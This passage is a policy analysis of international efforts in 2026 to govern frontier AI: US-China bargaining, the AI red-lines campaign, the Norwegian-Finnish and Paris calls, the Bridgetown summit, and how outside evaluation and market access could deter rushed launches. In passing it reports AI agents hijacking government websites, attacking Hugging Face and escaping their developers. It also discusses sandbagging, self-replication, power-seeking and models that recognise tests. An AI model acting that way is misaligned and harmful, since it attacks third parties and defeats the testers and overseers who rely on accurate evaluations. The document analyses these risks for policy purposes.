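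Trust is also easier with fewer parties. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a developer holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose that one racer is enough to make restraint fail for everyone, and that a developer is 90 per cent sure, independently, that each rival will hold back. Its confidence that all of them will is 90 per cent with one rival, 73 per cent (0.9³) with three, and 66 per cent with four, which is just below the two-thirds threshold. A group of five can therefore fall back into a race even though each member strongly trusts every other member.

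This advantage disappears if a government cannot bind its own companies. Five of the accord's signatories develop frontier models. If Washington cannot order them to slow down, Beijing has to trust each one separately, and if it is 90 per cent confident in each, it can be only 59 per cent confident in all five. The real figure could be higher, because companies watch one another and may hold back together. China has more control over its developers and already requires them to register public chatbots before launch, although mainly to control what the chatbots say. To make a credible promise, the United States would need the kind of law that the June order expressly avoids.

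The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for two rivals agreeing first and others joining later. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of the treaty. Other governments then negotiated changes, including a promise of disarmament.

Countries outside a two-state deal would still carry much of the risk. Besides the Australian government website, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German one, according to ThePrint. A channel between the United States and China would not have alerted Australia or Germany. Poorer countries have fewer means of coping. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited a World Bank report finding that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six (HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). If the two powers negotiated alone, they might reasonably protect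 themselves against each other's models and leave everyone else exposed to both countries' models.

The two countries would also need other countries' help to make a limit work. The chip rule of 16 November exists because Chinese companies can use computers outside China. A company barred from a large training run at home could similarly rent machines in a third country, unless that country admitted inspectors or enforced the limit itself. Governments that did not help write the deal would have less reason to do either.

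A bilateral deal may not last, either. The Geneva talks ended when one American presidency did, and the present talks depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A president can also withdraw from a treaty with many parties, but its institutions and inspectors would still be there if a successor wanted to return.

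The United States and China have not agreed to any inspections, penalties or limits on training. The comparison so far is therefore unfair to the UN, because it sets the UN's actual record against a hypothetical deal between the two states. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times before the Shenzhen meeting, considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina called a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred narrow steps such as technical exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises.

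These narrow steps suit two governments that don't trust each other. Brookings and Tsinghua University have led an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman said the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Mutual interest is also enough for a hotline between governments, because a government whose AI agents have escaped wants its rival to know that it is not attacking. A limit on training needs more than mutual interest, because each side would want the other to obey the limit while secretly exceeding it.

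In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the US-China dialogue on AI should next address what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments could each write the same minimum tests into their own law, without a global regulator or foreign inspectors in their laboratories. Each could see whether the other had passed the law, but not how strictly the other applied it. The United States would have to replace the voluntary access in Trump's June order with mandatory testing.

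## Red lines, frontier-model controls and the Bridgetown call

While the United States and China negotiated, scientists and other governments asked for rules that would cover every developer of frontier AI. A campaign launched in September 2025 called for outright bans by the end of 2026. In the autumn of 2026, Norway, Finland and France gathered signatures for outside testing of the most powerful models, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked all governments to agree on a common framework within a year. None of these calls is binding, and neither the United States nor China appears to have joined any of them.

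### Red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines came out as leaders gathered for the 2025 General Assembly. More than 200 people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the General Assembly, supported the call, saying that people would meet an intelligence higher than their own within a few years.

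The signatories asked governments for "clear and verifiable red lines" that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. They did not list the behaviours to ban. Many of them, including senior Chinese scientists such as Ya-Qin Zhang and Huang Tiejun, had also signed a separate statement in 2024 that did name some:

- autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself without human approval;
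- power-seeking;
- cyberattacks that a system carries out on its own;
- sandbagging, in which a system deliberately does badly on a test so that people underestimate it.

Some of these would be much easier to verify than others. A cyberattack leaves traces on the victim's computers, whereas a model that sandbags well will look harmless to the people testing it. Power-seeking is also hard to define, since an agent may ask for more computing time simply to finish its job.

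A ban on autonomous cyberattacks would also have to specify whether it covers only the attacks or also the building of agents capable of them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would plainly have violated either version, but a ban on attacks alone would have applied only after the damage. A ban on building such agents would have required OpenAI to stop earlier, along with developers whose agents find security flaws for defenders.

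A shared red line could weaken a race by making it less valuable to be first, because the leading developer would have to stop at the line while its rivals caught up. In the two-player example, this can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. But the leader gives up the most under such a rule, and in 2025 the leading country was already hostile to international rules. In its AI Action Plan, quoted by Transformer, the Trump administration complained of "burdensome regulations" and Chinese influence in international AI efforts.

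By early December 2026 the campaign had less than a month left, and the main UN processes had not produced the agreement it wanted. The red lines the OECD recommended in 2024 applied only to uses of AI, and the talks on autonomous weapons do not cover civilian systems that copy themselves. The governments that addressed frontier AI in the autumn of 2026 asked for tests and transparency instead of bans.

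### What 22 leaders asked for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI developers to arms manufacturers. If the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, governments would have stepped in, he argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, which is available in full as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three requests:

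- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

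Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the call at its launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, though several news reports counted 22 countries. The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The call remained open to other leaders, so the number may have grown.

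The leaders asked companies to put mandatory testing in their own protocols, so a company would be bound only by its own rules unless a government turned the request into law. The statement also sets no thresholds and creates no agency or global testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

The proposed institution would go beyond what the UN's advisory body recommended in 2024. Stubb personally preferred something like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He left the form open so that governments wary of the UN would not reject the idea for that reason alone.

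A duty to convene states when a model crosses a threshold could save time, though a meeting penalises nobody. Campaigners for a special session must collect requests from 97 governments. With an agreed trigger, governments would meet automatically, before the developer's home country could argue that there was nothing to discuss. This would work only if the developer had to report that its model had crossed the threshold, or if an outsider could find out.

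InfoCom reports that the organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown or a pause. Nine days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a slowdown, so these governments asked for less on the pace of development than one of the leading developers had. Their reason was diplomatic, since Stubb hoped to bring in the United States and China and thought that some guardrails would benefit both. A call to slow down would have made their signatures even less likely. But if neither country signs, the organisers will have given up the request most relevant to a race without gaining either signature.

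### The Paris Call and its signatures

Emmanuel Macron, who had not signed the Norwegian–Finnish call, launched another one on 9 November. About 50 people met in Paris and online, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, and Yoshua Bengio. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarises the resulting Paris Call for AI Security from a statement by the French presidency. The commitments are more specific than those in the Norwegian–Finnish text:

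| Who | What they promised |
|---|---|
| Developers of advanced models | To publish their systems' capabilities, limits and known risks; help qualified outsiders evaluate them; build ways to interrupt them; strengthen internal oversight |
| Governments | To open secure channels for whistleblowers; clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders |
| Governments, developers and researchers together | To set up a common framework for evaluating risks, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |

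The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in standard formats and collect them in one public repository. This would fix a large defect of the G7's company reports, which were hard to compare. However, the results a rival could learn most from are often the sensitive ones, such as how much a model helps someone design a pathogen. Public evaluation bodies might have to exchange those confidentially.

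The promise on whistleblowers may restrain a race more than it first appears to. If a company cuts ten weeks of tests to three because a competitor is about to launch, its staff will know and outsiders probably will not. A safe way for staff to report this would make detection more likely without on-site inspections. An official would still need the power to act on the report.

The French statement gives no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), but Arab48 reports that only six states signed at the launch: France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Leaders from all of these except France had already backed the Norwegian–Finnish call.

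Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone sent their leaders to the meeting, and the United States sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but none of the four was among the six. The European Union had no official representative there, and no Chinese official appears in the accounts of who attended. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchanges but said states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

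OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed. Their signatures matter more for a commercial race than most of the states' do, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly and each now knows that the other has made the same promises. The value of that knowledge depends on whether signatories keep their promises, and Mistral had not yet fulfilled its pledge to the OECD.

Two weeks after the launch, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders in a video message to a summit in Barbados, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres made a proposal to the whole UN membership at the same summit.

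### What Guterres proposed in Barbados

The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Guterres called on governments to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. By the close of the summit he was asking them to "begin discussions" on it. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what it would include:

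- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support so that every country can put these into practice.

The list has no limits on training, no capability thresholds and no penalties. Governments could add them, but they negotiated no text at Bridgetown. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the summit was meant to identify principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, not to adopt a treaty or binding rules. The call therefore came from Guterres, who repeated the proposal to the Security Council the next day.

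Guterres gave his most direct warning about racing on 16 September, in a remark quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026): "The world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety". He repeated the warning at Bridgetown. In a race to the bottom, a company or country gains by setting lower safety standards than the others, which can happen at any speed of development. Guterres also said he did not want to stop innovation, although in his farewell address to the General Assembly he had called for "responsible pacing" of AI.

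Guterres also wanted to strengthen national approaches without assuming a one-size-fits-all model, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). That aim is in tension with his warning, because if each country adapts the framework as it likes, one that wants to attract developers can weaken it. A common minimum would prevent this while leaving countries free to demand more, and his phrase "a common foundation for AI safety" suggests he had something like it in mind. But somebody would have to define the minimum precisely enough to tell whether a country meets it.

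A year is short for the UN, though governments have met a similar deadline before. In October 1996 Canada challenged other countries to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 of them did. But the United States, Russia and China did not sign, and an AI framework agreed without them would not cover most of the AI race.

Guterres, who set the deadline, leaves office at the end of December 2026 and will not be there to press for it. His successor had not been chosen at the time of the summit, but Guterres said he would advise that person to make control of AI a priority. Governments could still take up the proposal at the next Global Dialogue or in the review of the Global Digital Compact.

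### Money for testing

Guterres also asked again for a global fund to build countries' AI capacity. He has sought about $3 billion for it, less than 0.5% of the $650 billion that the Club of Rome's letter expected technology companies to spend. The fund would let countries test AI systems under local conditions, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*.

Local testing can find faults that a laboratory in London or San Francisco would miss. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's Scientific Panel, said that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. A developer in a hurry has good reason to cut these tests first, because each language brings in little revenue and headquarters may not notice a failure in one of them.

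Most governments are also new to the subject. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion of AI. The money would not directly slow OpenAI or its competitors, but it could give more governments grounds to refuse a model that its developer had tested badly.

### How outside evaluation would affect a rushed launch

Suppose a developer needs 12 weeks to test a new model properly but could rush the tests in 4. Outside evaluators need 6 weeks and start at the same time as the developer. If they report a serious fault, the developer needs another 14 weeks to fix the model and have it evaluated again. Assume the careful developer's model is sound, while the rushed one may not be. The table shows the weeks until release.

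| | Full testing | Rushed testing |
|---|---|---|
| No outside evaluation | 12 | 4 |
| Evaluation, but release need not wait for it | 12 | 4 |
| Release must wait, and evaluators report no fault | 12 | 6 |
| Release must wait, and evaluators report a fault | 20 | 20 |

Without outside evaluation, cutting tests brings the launch forward by eight weeks. If the release must wait for outside evaluation, and the evaluators find a fault in a rushed model with probability d, the rushed launch takes 6 + 14d weeks on average. This exceeds 12 weeks when d is above three sevenths, or about 43 per cent. Evaluators could therefore remove the advantage of rushing even if they missed more than half of the faulty models.

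Evaluators also need to avoid false alarms, because evaluation does nothing for safety if it delays careful and careless developers equally. If they wrongly report a fault for one in four sound models, a careful developer waits 14 weeks on average, and evaluators have to catch 57 per cent of rushed models to make rushing slower than working carefully.

The incentive to rush also depends on the consequences of failing an evaluation. Suppose the developer can fix a fault at once and needs only a second six-week evaluation. A rushed launch then takes 6 + 6d weeks on average, which is never more than 12, so the developer can expect to lose no time by submitting a half-tested model and letting the evaluators find the problems. Governments could prevent this by charging for repeat evaluations, sending failed models to the back of the queue, or refusing to start until the developer hands over its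 own test results.

The outcome depends on whether the developer has to delay release until testing is done. The Norwegian–Finnish call puts testing before deployment, so the release should wait, but the testing follows only the company's own protocol. The French statement on the Paris Call commits developers to helping evaluators, with no reported duty to hold a model back until the evaluators finish. In the example, the rushed model would go on sale in week 4 and the evaluators would publish their findings in week 6. Customers might then abandon the model, and that risk is some deterrent. But if the developer had released the weights for anyone to download, it could not withdraw them.

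The evaluators must also be independent in practice. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and the American aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees. A committee of the US House of Representatives criticised both the pressure and the delegation in 2020, after two crashes killed 346 people. AI evaluators' independence is similarly at risk if the developer pays them, chooses them, or can refuse them access to its next model after a bad report.

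Even good evaluators will find some dangers more often than others. They can check fairly directly whether a model will help an intruder break into a bank. A tendency to escape human control is harder to find because some models recognise tests, so d, the chance of detection, is probably lowest for the danger that most worries the red-lines campaigners. Evaluations could therefore make it unprofitable to sell an insecure model but still fail to stop an uncontrollable one.

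### Market access as a penalty

On enforcement, Macron argued in his message to Bridgetown that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of access to markets.

The two-player example gives a rough idea of how large those markets would have to be. Suppose they make up a share m of the world market and exclude any developer that races. If the rival is careful, racing is worth 4(1 − m) and being careful is worth 3, so being careful is better when m exceeds one quarter. If the rival races, racing is worth only 2(1 − m), because both developers are shut out of the restricted markets. A careful developer would have those markets to itself. If it earns 4 there and 1 elsewhere, it gets 1 + 3m on average, which is better than racing when m exceeds one fifth. Countries with just over a quarter of the world market could therefore make caution the better choice whatever the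 rival does.

The European Union accounts for a little over a sixth of the world economy, and Britain, Japan and Canada together for about 9 per cent. On that crude measure, all four would have to take part. Japan and Britain had not signed the Paris Call at its launch. France, Finland and the Netherlands cannot easily act on their own, because the AI Act sets common rules for the single market and generally stops member states from adding their own restrictions. Macron's idea therefore needs the EU's support, but no EU official was at his meeting.

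His condition, as he worded it, is also too easy to meet, because a developer can agree to principles and then cut its tests. It would exclude only companies that refuse to sign. To change developers' incentives, governments would have to make access depend on passing an independent evaluation, or at least on publishing the results.

Retaliation is the main political risk. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. A government that shut out an American model would also deprive its own firms of it, including those that use such models to find security flaws. Countries could bear both harms more easily if they acted together, since the United States would find it harder to punish thirty countries than one.

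Small countries have the greatest need to act as a group. At Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley was asked whether a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government should have an off switch for the laboratory's models. She said yes to both and spoke of making such protection a condition of sale. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company might leave rather than accept its terms.

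The switch would also need careful design. If Barbados cut off local access to a model, Barbadian customers would lose it, but an agent running on servers abroad could carry on attacking the bank. The developer would have to shut the agent down, and might not know that it had escaped. The Paris Call's promise of ways to interrupt a system addresses this better than a national switch, provided that the developer has to use them when another country asks.

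### Can calls that bind nobody restrain anyone?

Critics of the Norwegian–Finnish call found it too slow and too weak. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, argued that governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he instead wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, also asked for criminal liability, and for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors.

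Spielkamp is right that some governments could act now. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that refuses. Hacking laws are less promising because they usually require intent, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to break into Hugging Face. Civil liability would be easier to establish, and the governments that signed the Paris Call promised to clarify it for large-scale harm. Governments could take either course and still pursue an international agreement, although ministers may sign a call instead of enforcing a law.

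A voluntary promise can also acquire some legal force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice. If a developer says that it lets independent experts evaluate every advanced model and then does not, it risks legal action that it would not have faced had it stayed silent. The promise has to be specific for this to work, because a commitment to "strengthen oversight" would be almost impossible to break.

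Calls can also gain support after a change of government. The Trump administration did not join the Paris Call on security in cyberspace, which Macron launched in 2018, but the United States signed it three years later under Joe Biden. China and Russia never signed, and states continued to hack one another, so the Paris Call is better evidence that a call can gain signatories over time than that it changes how states behave.

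Many people doubt that outsiders have any leverage. Guterres himself said that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, a report carried by Head Topics, describes international regulation of AI as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. The companies are also divided, with the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanting development to continue at full speed.

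The signatories do control a few things that developers need. The Netherlands, which signed both the Norwegian–Finnish and the Paris calls, is home to ASML, whose lithography machines the makers of advanced chips need. The Dutch government could in principle refuse export licences for new machines unless the chips went to developers that accepted independent evaluation. This would take effect slowly, because machines already sold would keep working, and the resulting shortage would affect every buyer of advanced chips. ASML also relies on American components, which gives the United States some control over its exports.

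Countries that host data centres can exert leverage more quickly, by writing conditions into permits and power contracts. The United Arab Emirates, where American companies are building large AI sites, signed the Norwegian–Finnish call. But most of the largest clusters are still in the United States and China, so a developer could move its most sensitive training home. Host countries will gain leverage if shortages of power and land push more of that training abroad.
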